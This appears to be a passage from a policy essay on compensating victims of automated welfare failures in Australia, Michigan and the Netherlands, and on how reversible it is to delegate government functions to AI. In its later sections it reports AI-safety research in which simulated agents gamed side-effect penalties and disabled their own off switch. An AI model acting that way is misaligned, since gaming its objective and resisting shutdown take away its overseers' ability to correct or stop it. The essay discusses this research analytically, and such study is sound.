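Michael Pitt, a lawyer for the claimants, told Bridge Michigan that every member of the class would receive "more than 100 percent of their losses". US$20 million comes to US$6,250 a person before legal fees, and the state had already returned much of the money the agency took, so the claim is plausible for those sums but not for everything lost by someone who went bankrupt. Pitt seems to have recognised this, because he added that people who had suffered a "traumatic life event" would get substantially more.

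### The Dutch promise

Van Dam and colleagues recount that in March 2020 a Dutch advisory committee proposed compensating parents who had wrongly had to repay €10,000 or more. It expected at most about 1,800 people to qualify. The next day the cabinet lowered the threshold to €1,500 and expected 20,000 to qualify. That December, after a parliamentary inquiry published its report, the cabinet promised €30,000 to every parent who passed a light check. Almost 18,000 people had applied by February 2021, almost 50,000 by the end of that year, and about 70,000 in the end.

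Dutch officials finished assessing parents' compensation claims in the childcare benefits scandal at the end of 2025. According to the ministry's letter of February 2026, recognised parents had received at least €30,000 each, and €40,400 on average. Parents with larger losses can apply for more, and their children receive a separate payment.

The children's payment is between €2,000 and €10,000, depending on the child's age, and was not designed to match what the child lost. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the State liable to three children who had already received €22,000 between them and whose mother had received €197,092. The fullest account is on a partisan site, De Dagelijkse Standaard (*Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*), but Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) describe the same finding of liability in their parliamentary questions,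 *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

The State had always argued that children have no claim of their own, because the benefit belonged to their parents. The court agreed that the benefit rules protect only the parent, but it still found the State liable, because the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires governments to weigh a child's interests and officials could have foreseen that demands of this size would harm the whole family. The tax authority had reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, only part of it rightly, and the mother said she had lost her home twice. The court treated the children's payment as support rather than compensation for actual damage. It also considered the family exceptional, so most other children cannot rely on the ruling. The court has not yet set the amount of compensation.

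The cabinet aims to have compensated all parents financially by the end of 2027. Van Dam and colleagues had urged it to drop that date and put the quality of the scheme ahead of speed. The obstacle is claims for additional losses, which more than 20,000 parents had filed by June 2026. A committee used to work out each parent's actual loss, but it could help only about 900 people a year and had 9,000 waiting. The ministry therefore began moving those waiting to two routes that pay fixed sums for particular kinds of harm.

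A foundation set up by Princess Laurentien runs one of these routes. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the foundation was completing about 300 applications a month in September 2026, and that the responsible minister said it needed to reach at least 675. Over the 15 months to the end of 2027, it would complete about 4,500 applications at the first rate and 10,100 at the second. The government will probably miss its date unless the foundation more than doubles its pace very soon.

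| | Main payments | Recipients | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Refunds, then A$112 million, then A$475 million | About 125,000 people registered for the A$475 million | Second settlement: from October 2026, with individual awards from mid-2028 |
| Michigan | Refunds of about US$20.8 million, then US$20 million | About 3,200 people share the second sum | Final approval in January 2024 |
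| Netherlands | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent, and more for larger losses | About 44,000 parents | Government aims to finish by the end of 2027 |

### Did the Dutch pay people who were not wronged?

In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 of those 44,000 parents had not been victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the story, which relied on seven people close to the scheme and on internal emails and memos. At the minimum payment, 20,000 mistaken awards would have cost €600 million, about 5 per cent of the €11.5 billion that the ministry expected to spend on the whole operation in 2025.

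The dispute is about whether the tax authority wrote to parents before stopping their childcare benefit. Every year it writes to parents whose childcare figures are missing or do not match, and sends a reminder if they do not answer. If it stopped the benefit without writing first, the parent had no chance to respond, and this counted as bias under the compensation scheme. *NRC*'s sources said that many parents paid on this ground had in fact received letters, and that senior officials and ministers ignored warnings about this because they were afraid of seeming to mistreat the same people again.

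Eerenberg (2026), the state secretary for finance, gave parliament a more sympathetic history. Staff who had handled files by hand kept no central record of their letters, and people assumed that the records of the automated mailings were just as incomplete. In 2020 the government therefore decided, with broad support in parliament, to give priority to the parent's own account. Some officials questioned this over the years, but nobody reported a specific, usable database until the summer of 2024. The government's auditors, Auditdienst Rijk, examined it, and in February 2026 Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that its information was considered correct and complete.

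One family had received €718,250, including €430,250 for the mother, and the three children sued the State for more. On 24 June 2026 the district court for the central Netherlands rejected their claim that the State had acted unlawfully. The database showed that the tax authority had sent the mother requests and reminders.

Members of parliament asked whether the State had therefore paid the family for nothing. Eerenberg replied that the court had found only that the children failed to show which decisions were unlawful and why. The administrative courts alone can rule on whether a parent counts as a victim under the compensation law. This is legally correct, and the children could still appeal. But it remains unclear what the State was compensating the mother for if it had asked her for the information and she had not replied.

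By the end of June the State had used the database in eight civil cases, and in each it found letters to a parent it had compensated for not receiving any. These cases may not be representative, because the State had little reason to bring up the records where they didn't help it, and Eerenberg pointed out that parents who sue are not typical of the rest.

In its letter of July 2026, the Ministerie van Financiën called the *NRC* account incorrect and incomplete. It mainly argued that mailing records alone are not enough to determine who was wronged. Officials looked at five criteria for bias, including needlessly broad demands for documents and refusals over the slightest irregularity, and a parent could meet several at once. Someone who received every letter may still have lost a whole year's benefit over a trivial mistake. Officials never recorded a missing letter as a separate ground,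 so they would have to reassess everyone to count the parents whose cases depended on one. This is a good argument against inferring 20,000 mistakes from the mailing records.

The ministry also wrote that the database shows only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how anyone answered. That is hard to reconcile with the auditors' description of the database as covering both letters sent and replies received. Eerenberg described it the same way a week later. It would be more defensible for the ministry to say that the database contains only the replies somebody registered, since a parent may have telephoned or sent documents that nobody matched to the file.

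About 34,000 parents were recognised as victims of institutional bias for at least one year, so there was room for many mistakes. The State seems quite likely to have paid thousands of people without good grounds, but nobody has established that the number was 20,000.

The government has promised never to reclaim any of the money, so some people will keep €30,000 or more to which they had no right while others with serious losses are still waiting. Reclaiming it would be worse. The State would be using an administrative record to demand large sums, years later, from families who had probably spent the money, including some it really had wronged. The tax authority caused the scandal in much the same way, so the government has good reason to make even mistaken payments irreversible. It can still avoid making more of them, and the ministry is considering whether to check the database before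 making further payments under the follow-up schemes.

### Why a fast remedy is often inaccurate

If someone had challenged a clawback a month later, an official could have checked the file and telephoned the parent. Eight years later, the parent may not remember whether a letter came. Van Dam and colleagues found that officials had to assemble each parent's file from more than twenty computer systems.

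With good records, officials can pay nearly everyone who was wronged and hardly anyone who was not. As records disappear, the two groups become harder to tell apart, and a rule that pays more of the wronged will also pay more of the others. In a hypothetical scheme, 1,000 parents apply, of whom 600 were wronged. A strict rule pays only parents with documents, which covers 300 of the wronged and 20 of the other 400, whose papers are misleading. A lenient rule pays anyone with a plausible story, which covers 570 of the wronged and 240 of the others.

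| Rule | Wronged parents paid | Wronged parents refused | Others paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 300 | 300 | 20 |
| Lenient | 570 | 30 | 240 |

The lenient rule pays 270 more wronged parents and 220 more people who were not wronged. If R is the harm of refusing a wronged parent and M is the cost of paying someone by mistake, leniency is the better choice when:

270 × R > 220 × M

That holds even if refusing a wronged parent is slightly less bad than a mistaken payment, and most people would think it much worse. If only 200 of the 1,000 were wronged, the lenient rule would pay 90 more wronged parents and 440 more of the others, so R would have to be almost five times M for the lenient rule to be better. A generous payment can lower the share of applicants who were wronged by attracting people with weaker cases. Dutch applications almost tripled in the ten months after February 2021, although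 many of the new applicants were probably genuine victims who had only just heard of the scheme.

Investigating each case thoroughly avoids this choice only if the investigations are quick. At 900 cases a year, the committee would have needed ten years to clear its queue. People's memories and papers would have kept deteriorating while they waited, making the investigations less accurate over time.

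The compensation scheme treated a missing letter as evidence against the State, much as the original clawbacks had often treated a missing reply as evidence against the parent. Both are shortcuts, but the scheme's is much fairer because the State sent the letters and should have kept track of them, and because the treasury bears the cost of an error instead of a household. The scheme's main mistake was probably to keep relying on the shortcut when it had a database. Officials could have quickly looked up each name to see which cases needed a closer look before they paid.

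Australia and the Netherlands have both tried to offer a fast remedy alongside an accurate one. In Australia, a claimant with good evidence can wait until 2028 and may get far more than the fixed payment. Individual calculation is less attractive in the Netherlands, where a parent who requests it must show that the clawbacks plausibly caused the family's losses, a link the fixed-sum routes largely assume. The ministry expects that many parents who choose it would get less than the fixed sum, and they cannot go back to the fixed offer afterwards. Only parents with unusually large and well-documented losses have much reason to try it.

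### Apology and accountability

Some people lost their reputations, which an official admission can partly restore when money can't. This is true for Dutch parents whose own children had thought they were fraudsters. Van Dam and colleagues put listening and acknowledgement first among the useful things the government can do, ahead of compensation and practical support.

Accuracy matters more when the State recognises someone as a victim than when it makes a payment. A parent can spend €30,000 whether or not her neighbour deserved the same sum. But if the State recognises people as victims after a light check, and a newspaper then reports that almost half of them were not, the recognition is worth less to the actual victims.

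For the children who were taken into care, an explanation may be as important as an apology. About 300 of them asked parliament to have their cases reviewed individually, according to EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing*. Elianne Zijlstra, a professor at the University of Groningen, said her university had been ready to carry out the reviews since 2022 but needed the government's consent. She thinks a review could help restore contact between children and parents, and also help those who are now adults or do not want to go back. The government has so far left the matter to a state commission that is looking at placements in general. Like the letters, these reviews get harder to provide with time, and for the same reason.

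Australia agreed to pay A$475 million without admitting liability. This is common in settlements, because defendants are often more willing to pay if they don't have to admit fault, but it leaves claimants without any legal acknowledgement of what the money is for. The judge partly made up for this when, according to SBS, he thanked Jennifer Miller and Kathleen Madgwick for their fortitude and criticised officials who had been "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions.

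In a chapter that stayed sealed until 2026, the royal commission named the people it thought others should investigate. Canberra Daily reports that the royal commission referred the former prime minister Scott Morrison and five senior public servants to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, and asked the police and professional bodies to look into other allegations. The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, said it had been important to let those inquiries finish first. That is a fair reason for secrecy, especially as the anti-corruption commission cleared four of the six. The other two were Mark Withnell, who had misled colleagues, and Serena Wilson, who had misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission classed what both had done as serious corrupt conduct.

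Neither of them will face criminal charges as a result. The anti-corruption commission said there was too little admissible evidence, because a criminal court could not hear key admissions made during the commission's investigation. Witnesses tell more to inquiries that can force them to answer, but prosecutors usually cannot use those answers against them. A government that wants a full account of what went wrong may therefore have to give up some chance of a conviction.

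De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". A conviction would not have paid for her daughter's care in 2017, but it might have helped protect other people from false debts in the future, since officials have a stronger reason not to mislead an ombudsman if they expect to be held accountable for it.

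## Which kind of reversibility matters when functions are delegated to AI

A government that hands a function to an AI may find out only later that the system is faulty. Economists have a method for working out how valuable it is to be able to stop the system then. The same method shows that a government can have good reason not to start a system even when it is certain it could stop it later.

### What the ability to stop is worth

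The method goes back to the example of a redwood forest, which an authority can log later but can never restore once logged. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such irreversible activities to some extent. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average will choose the irreversible course too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

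Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in two periods. Developing the land in the first period settles its use in the second. An authority that leaves it alone learns at the start of the second period what development would be worth, and can then choose. If B is the second-period benefit of developing compared with preserving, and E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true, then:

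option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

The first term is what the authority can expect if it chooses after learning B, and the second is what it can expect if it chooses beforehand. The difference is never negative, because an authority that learns B can still make the choice it would have made without knowing B. Fisher admits that ignoring this difference may seem irrational, but says that generations of cost–benefit analysts, including himself, have done so.

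The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same idea to business in 1994. In Fisher's version of their model, a firm can build a widget factory at a cost it cannot recover, and next year the price of widgets will either rise or fall permanently. Building now may be profitable on average, but a firm that waits a year can see whether the price has risen before deciding to build, so the option to wait is itself valuable.

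The same arithmetic applies to delegation. Suppose a system has a 0.8 probability of being sound and a 0.2 probability of being faulty. Compared with leaving the work to officials, a sound system gains 10 per period and a faulty one loses 30. The government can use the system for two periods, and everyone learns after the first whether it is sound.

The first period is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If nobody can stop the system, the second period is also worth 2, for a total of 4. If the government can stop a faulty system, it avoids the loss in the second period, which is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The total is then 10, which is 6 more than without the ability to stop.

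The government could also run a harmless trial, in which officials keep making the decisions and nobody acts on the software's answers. This yields nothing in the first period and 8 in the second.

| Arrangement | Value if a faulty system loses 30 | Value if it loses 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation that nobody can stop | 4 | −8 |
| Stoppable delegation | 10 | 4 |
| Harmless trial, then delegation if the system is sound | 8 | 8 |
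| Stoppable delegation with first-period losses fully restored | 16 | 16 |

Starting at once is slightly better than holding a trial when a faulty system causes a loss of 30, and the two are equal at a loss of 40. At a loss of 60, starting at once is worth half as much as the trial, even though the government can still stop the system. Above 80, starting at once is worse than never delegating.

Stopping the system prevents losses in the second period but does not reverse those from the first. If someone could fully restore those losses at no cost, delegation would be worth 16 however large they were. Restoring a third of a loss of 60 would raise the value of starting at once from 4 to 8, equal to the value of the trial. But restoration is rarely free, and if undoing a loss of 60 costs the government 60, the value of starting at once is still 4. Restoration is most useful when a small payment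 prevents a large loss, as an early refund can.

The example assumes that people act on what they learn. Robodebt had something close to a harmless trial in 2014, when the department compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that nearly all of them differed. The department went ahead anyway. Being able to stop a faulty system doesn't help if the agency won't do it. According to the OECD, this kind of option value also requires an opportunity to learn, and an agency that never checks a sample of its decisions can run a system for years without learning much.

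Fisher argues that the environmental and business versions of option value are equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, treats them as two concepts, and they can give different numbers. Suppose nobody can stop the system and its faults cost 30. Waiting is worth 8 with the information and 2 without it, and delegating now is worth 4. The business version subtracts the value of delegating now from the value of waiting with the information, which gives 4. The environmental version subtracts the value of waiting without the information instead, which gives 6, though both versions favour waiting here.

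Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, extends the argument to digital actions whose consequences nobody can undo, such as publishing a criminal sentence. Li argues that AI systems built to maximise expected value treat such an action as a one-off calculation and so commit too early. The warning is fair for calculations that leave out later choices. But every figure in the table is an expected value, and the table still favours the trial when the loss is 60. A system that estimated what it would learn by waiting could reach the same answer.

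### Savings and deaths on one scale

The table measures savings and harms on one scale, so a large enough saving can outweigh any harm. If a sound system gains 20 per period instead of 10, and a faulty one still loses 60, starting at once is worth 20 and the trial 16. Starting at once now comes out ahead, although the people harmed in the first period are as badly off as before. If some of them die, the government has in effect accepted their deaths in return for lower costs.

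Refusing all such trades would be unworkable, since governments accept some risk to life whenever they build a road. Li cites the philosopher Hans Jonas's less absolute view that irreversible catastrophes deserve disproportionate weight, though somebody still has to decide how much weight to give them.

A government could instead keep two accounts. One would cover money, including losses that a refund can make good. The other would estimate how many irreversible harms to expect and who is likely to suffer them. Ministers would set a limit on those harms before looking at the savings. The limit would be a value judgement, but the public could see and dispute it. Separate accounts would also show that the savings go to the treasury while the harms fall on people who may gain nothing from the scheme. Robodebt turned out to have no savings to weigh, since it cost more than it brought in.

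### Which question each kind of reversal answers

System reversal, decision reversal and restoration each help to answer a different question about delegation.

| Kind of reversal | Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System reversal | Can people take the function back? | Whether staff can still do the work, and whether someone has the power and the will to stop the software |
| Decision reversal | Can the agency find and cancel the wrong decisions? | Whether records show how the system reached each decision |
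| Restoration | Is it acceptable to learn from mistakes made on real people? | What happened to wrongly treated people after the correction |

Restoration also affects which decisions can take effect without review. An agency that can put a mistake right completely can act first and correct itself later, but otherwise someone has to catch the mistake before the decision takes effect.

Handing a function to AI can be hard to reverse even when the harm from its mistakes is easy to repair, and vice versa. Suppose a city lets an AI plan its rubbish collections. When the AI misses a street, a lorry comes the next day and no one is much worse off, so trial and error is fine. After twenty years, though, nobody at the city may know how to plan the routes, and the city could not take the function back without a long and messy interruption. With Robodebt, by contrast, the department could return to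 its old methods but could not restore everyone it had harmed.

### Whether people can take a function back

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. People control these systems openly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have a less visible influence because the systems need human workers and judgement to function. As AI replaces those workers and their judgement, this influence could shrink step by step until the loss is "effectively irreversible".

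Officials in a welfare office have the less visible influence on a small scale. An official who thinks a debt looks absurd can ring the employer, put the file aside or complain. Staff at Michigan's agency did complain about MiDAS, but their managers did not listen. When software handles a case from start to finish, no official can notice that something is wrong.

Delegating a task falls far short of permanently losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing their influence and permanently lacking any realistic means of restoring it. The welfare schemes came nowhere near meeting this definition, because courts, agencies and governments all kept the means to end them.

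Two recent models try to describe how people could lose those means. *The enrichment paradox* concerns skill. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) tracks human capability H and the share of tasks delegated D, both on a scale from 0 to 1. People learn from the tasks they still perform, at a rate α, and forget at a rate β as they delegate more:

change in H = α(1 − D)H(1 − H) − βDH

In the model, people can only build on skill they already have. If H is zero, both terms are zero, so taking the AI away does not bring the skill back.

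This trap is permanent only if no skill is left. Any remaining skill grows again once people resume the work, but slowly if there is little of it. With an invented learning rate of 0.5 a year and no delegation, an organisation with 20 per cent of its full skill would recover to 50 per cent in about three years. Starting from 1 per cent, it would need about nine years, and from 0.1 per cent about fourteen. Whether that counts as reversible depends on how long the public can do without the service. A real agency might recover faster by hiring people from elsewhere or reading old manuals, neither of which is in the model.

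Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which institutions cannot rebuild lost human capacity through their normal processes. Rebuilding would still be possible in principle, but it would cost so much more than using the AI that no institution would choose it. In Sahoo's model, capacity shrinks each year by 8 per cent of its current level under full delegation, and by another 9 per cent if nobody uses it. At those rates, half of it is gone in less than four years, and the simulations reach the threshold after 15 to 20 years. With faster or slower rates, they reach it after 8 to 50 years.

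The equation for capacity in Sahoo's model contains nothing that could increase it, so the model assumes permanent decline and the simulations cannot confirm it. Sahoo still finds it reassuring for the theory that a threshold appears at every rate tested. The historical evidence is weak too. Sahoo puts American federal spending on prevention at US$92 billion in 2024 and also at roughly 52 per cent of the federal budget, although that budget runs to trillions of dollars.

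The threshold is still useful for an agency that wants to be able to return decisions from software to people. Sahoo argues that the ability to deliberate fades with disuse, and recommends reserving some decisions for people. A welfare agency could do this cheaply by giving officials a random 5 per cent of cases to decide from scratch. The officials would stay in practice, and any differences between their results and the software's would be an early sign of a fault.

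*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Lawsuits and scandals interrupted Robodebt and MiDAS. This is some evidence against a smooth slide into dependence, though uninterrupted failures are the least likely to become known. Both schemes were also short enough that many staff still remembered the previous method, which might not be true after twenty years.

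### Whether an earlier state remains reachable

AI safety researchers have tried to define reversibility so that a machine can calculate it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted software agents to do a task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. They trained agents in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares, and subtracted a penalty for side effects from each agent's reward.

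An obvious penalty depends on whether the agent could still return to the starting state. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. If the time taken doesn't matter and each action has only one possible result, R is 1 when y is reachable from x and 0 when it is not. The penalty is 1 minus the value of R from the current state to the starting state.

Penalising an agent for making the starting state unreachable has two faults. An agent that breaks one vase has already made that state unreachable, so it receives the full penalty, and breaking another ninety-nine adds nothing to it. The agent is also penalised for changes it did not cause. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a piece of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent can avoid the penalty by taking it away, and some of the agents penalised for departing from the starting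 state did so.

Relative reachability instead compares what is still possible with what would have been possible if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had not acted, which is close to the standard of restoration. Returning the world to its starting state is more like sending an eight-year-old home from foster care and treating her as if she were still four.

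In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt and break. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because they were penalized for departing from a baseline in which they did nothing and the vase broke. Krakovna and colleagues removed this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, instead of doing nothing from the beginning. With that baseline, agents using relative reachability avoided all of these mistakes.

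The penalty still depends on what the description of a state includes. If the description records only whether a person owes a debt, the penalty for a false demand is 0, because the agency can cancel the debt and both possible states remain reachable. If it also records whether the person's family has its house, there are four possible states. When the same false demand has cost the family the house for good, the two states in which they have it are out of reach, and the penalty is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

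A longer description does not solve the problem by itself. Adding whether the person is alive gives eight states. Losing the house for good puts four of them out of reach, and so does a death, so both score 0.5. A permanent scratch on the person's watch would also score 0.5 if the description included the watch's condition. Krakovna and colleagues recognise that people care much more about reaching some states than others, and suggest giving those states more weight, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. Someone still has to judge what matters, as they do when defining irreversible harm.

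*Low impact agency* (2023) groups relative reachability with a later measure, attainable utility, which looks at how well an agent could still pursue various goals. Attainable utility may be closer to what people mind about losing a house, since it would register a family's reduced ability to live as it wants. But nobody could calculate either measure exactly for a country's welfare recipients. Relative reachability compares every possible pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues found practical only in gridworlds.

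They also tested whether an agent would disable its own off switch to finish its task. When the baseline was inaction from the start, agents penalised only for reducing what was reachable disabled the switch. Agents penalised for any change in what was reachable left it alone, but that penalty can also discourage improvements. A rule meant to limit irreversible damage can fail to protect people's ability to stop the system, so designers who want both restoration and system reversal have to check for each separately.

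### Small risks in very many decisions

A risk that is negligible in one decision can become close to certain when a system makes hundreds of thousands. If each of N decisions has an independent chance p of causing irreversible harm, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) use this formula to warn that organisations often mistake a low error rate for a low overall risk. With an invented p of 1 in 100,000 and an N of 470,000, roughly the number of debts Australia refunded or cancelled, the chance of at least one harm is about 99 per cent, and the expected number of harms is 4.7. With the same p, reducing N to the 20,000 cases that Australian officials used to investigate each year would lower the chance to about 18 per cent.

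Shu and Wei state that the formula depends on the decisions being independent. Decisions made by one piece of software usually aren't independent, because a faulty rule produces wrong answers in many cases at once. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the rule is sound and harms nobody, and a 10 per cent chance that it is faulty and gives each decision a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing irreversible harm. The average risk per decision is still 1 in 100,000, and the expected number of harms is still 4.7. But the chance of any harm is only about 10 per cent, and if the rule is faulty, the expected number is 47.

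Dropping independence therefore makes harm less likely but much worse when it happens. It also makes a trial more useful, because a fault in a shared rule will show up repeatedly, while an independent mistake reveals little about other decisions. Reviewers should look for wrong decisions rather than wait for irreversible harm, which is far rarer. Even with the faulty rule, a live test on 1,000 people would have only about a 10 per cent chance of causing one such harm, so officials could easily conclude that the system was safe. If the rule gets most debts wrong, an officer who checks twenty files by hand will almost certainly find out.

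Engin and colleagues describe another effect that is hard to see in single cases. A welfare system may slightly disadvantage one group in every decision, even though each decision looks defensible on its own. An appeal can correct one person's result, but only someone who examines the decisions together will notice the disadvantage to the group.

### Which decisions need review first

Shu and Wei propose that AI should have no authority to carry out decisions that are very hard to reverse. Their examples include the use of force, shutting down critical infrastructure and binding legal rulings. They argue that this would let people stay in control of a system without proving that it is always right.

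Their test would probably miss many welfare debts because it considers how hard the decision is to reverse. A department can cancel a debt in minutes but may be unable to return the person who paid it to their earlier situation. The difficulty of restoring that situation is therefore a better guide to where review should come first.

Agencies can judge reversibility separately for each step of a case. Software can compare two sets of records without leaving anyone worse off. Taking money from someone's wages is at the other extreme. A letter asking about income falls between the two. Most people can answer one without lasting harm, yet one of the deaths the royal commission linked to Robodebt followed such a letter. Having an official approve every letter would be expensive and might achieve little. It would probably help more to test the wording, print a telephone number on the letter and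 have someone contact people whose files show they are vulnerable.

It also matters who bears the loss from a mistake. Software that approves benefits without review will sometimes pay people too much, which a treasury can absorb, but software that refuses benefits without review will leave some people with nothing to live on. An agency can therefore let software approve claims much more freely than refuse them, provided it does not later demand the whole amount back, as the Dutch tax authority did.

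Engin and colleagues go further and argue that a person must take part in any decision with irreversible consequences, not just check the output afterwards, however capable the software is. They call such decisions, along with those involving fundamental rights or coercion, the "non-delegable core" of government. Their reason is that people can hold an official responsible and remove them from office. This is a serious argument about legitimacy, but human participation doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. Dutch officials took part in decisions that ruined families. Engin and colleagues also recognise that the better a system performs, the harder it becomes for anyone to second-guess it.

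### Officials make irreversible mistakes too

A fair comparison has to include the harm officials would have done without the software. Officials who are careless, tired or prejudiced can also ruin people's lives. Engin and colleagues accept that a well-designed algorithm can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and challenge. If software makes the same decisions with half as many irreversible mistakes, keeping the work with officials would harm more people.

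That argument assumes that the number of decisions stays the same. If officials cause irreversible harm in 1 case in 50,000 and handle 20,000 cases, the expected number of harms is 0.4. Software that is twice as safe but handles 470,000 cases causes an expected 4.7, almost twelve times as many. A government replacing officials with software should therefore compare total harm as well as error rates, and decide separately whether to pursue the extra cases. More decisions may well be good where they bring people help they would otherwise not get.

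Delay can also cause irreversible harm. In the example with a loss of 30, starting at once was worth 10 and holding a trial was worth 8, so the trial reduced the value by 2. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that waiting often reduces the total benefit and can mean missing an opportunity entirely. If a faster system would get money to people before they were evicted, someone may lose their home with every month of testing. Engin and colleagues agree that a government can fail the public by not using a system that would clearly help.

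This is a good reason to keep trials short and to start with the decisions that are easiest to put right. It is a weaker reason to skip the trial, because nobody yet knows whether the system is better. The case for delay also depends on the function. An agency that has left a debt for three years can usually leave it for another month, but a person applying for emergency housing can't wait that long. For emergency housing, an agency might let software approve applications immediately and send every proposed refusal to an official.

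### What fixed rules can show about AI

Robodebt and MiDAS followed fixed rules, so their failures may be a poor guide to AI that can plan and adapt. Engin and colleagues also distinguish fixed-rule systems from agentic ones, which pursue goals through a series of actions. An agentic system might detect that a yearly total doesn't show income for a particular fortnight and request details from the employer. It might also make mistakes that follow no obvious rule, which would be harder to find.

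The objection applies most strongly to using these cases to predict system reversal. A system that handles whole cases for many years could leave an agency with few people who know how to do the work. Krakovna and colleagues also showed that even very simple software agents can learn to disable an off switch if the reward favours it. The quick halt to MiDAS's automatic findings is poor evidence about either problem.

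This objection is much weaker against the evidence on restoration. Once an agency has taken a quarter of someone's wages, the consequences depend on their savings, their rent and how long the mistake lasts. A more capable system might make fewer false demands, but it would not make a wrongful eviction any easier to undo.
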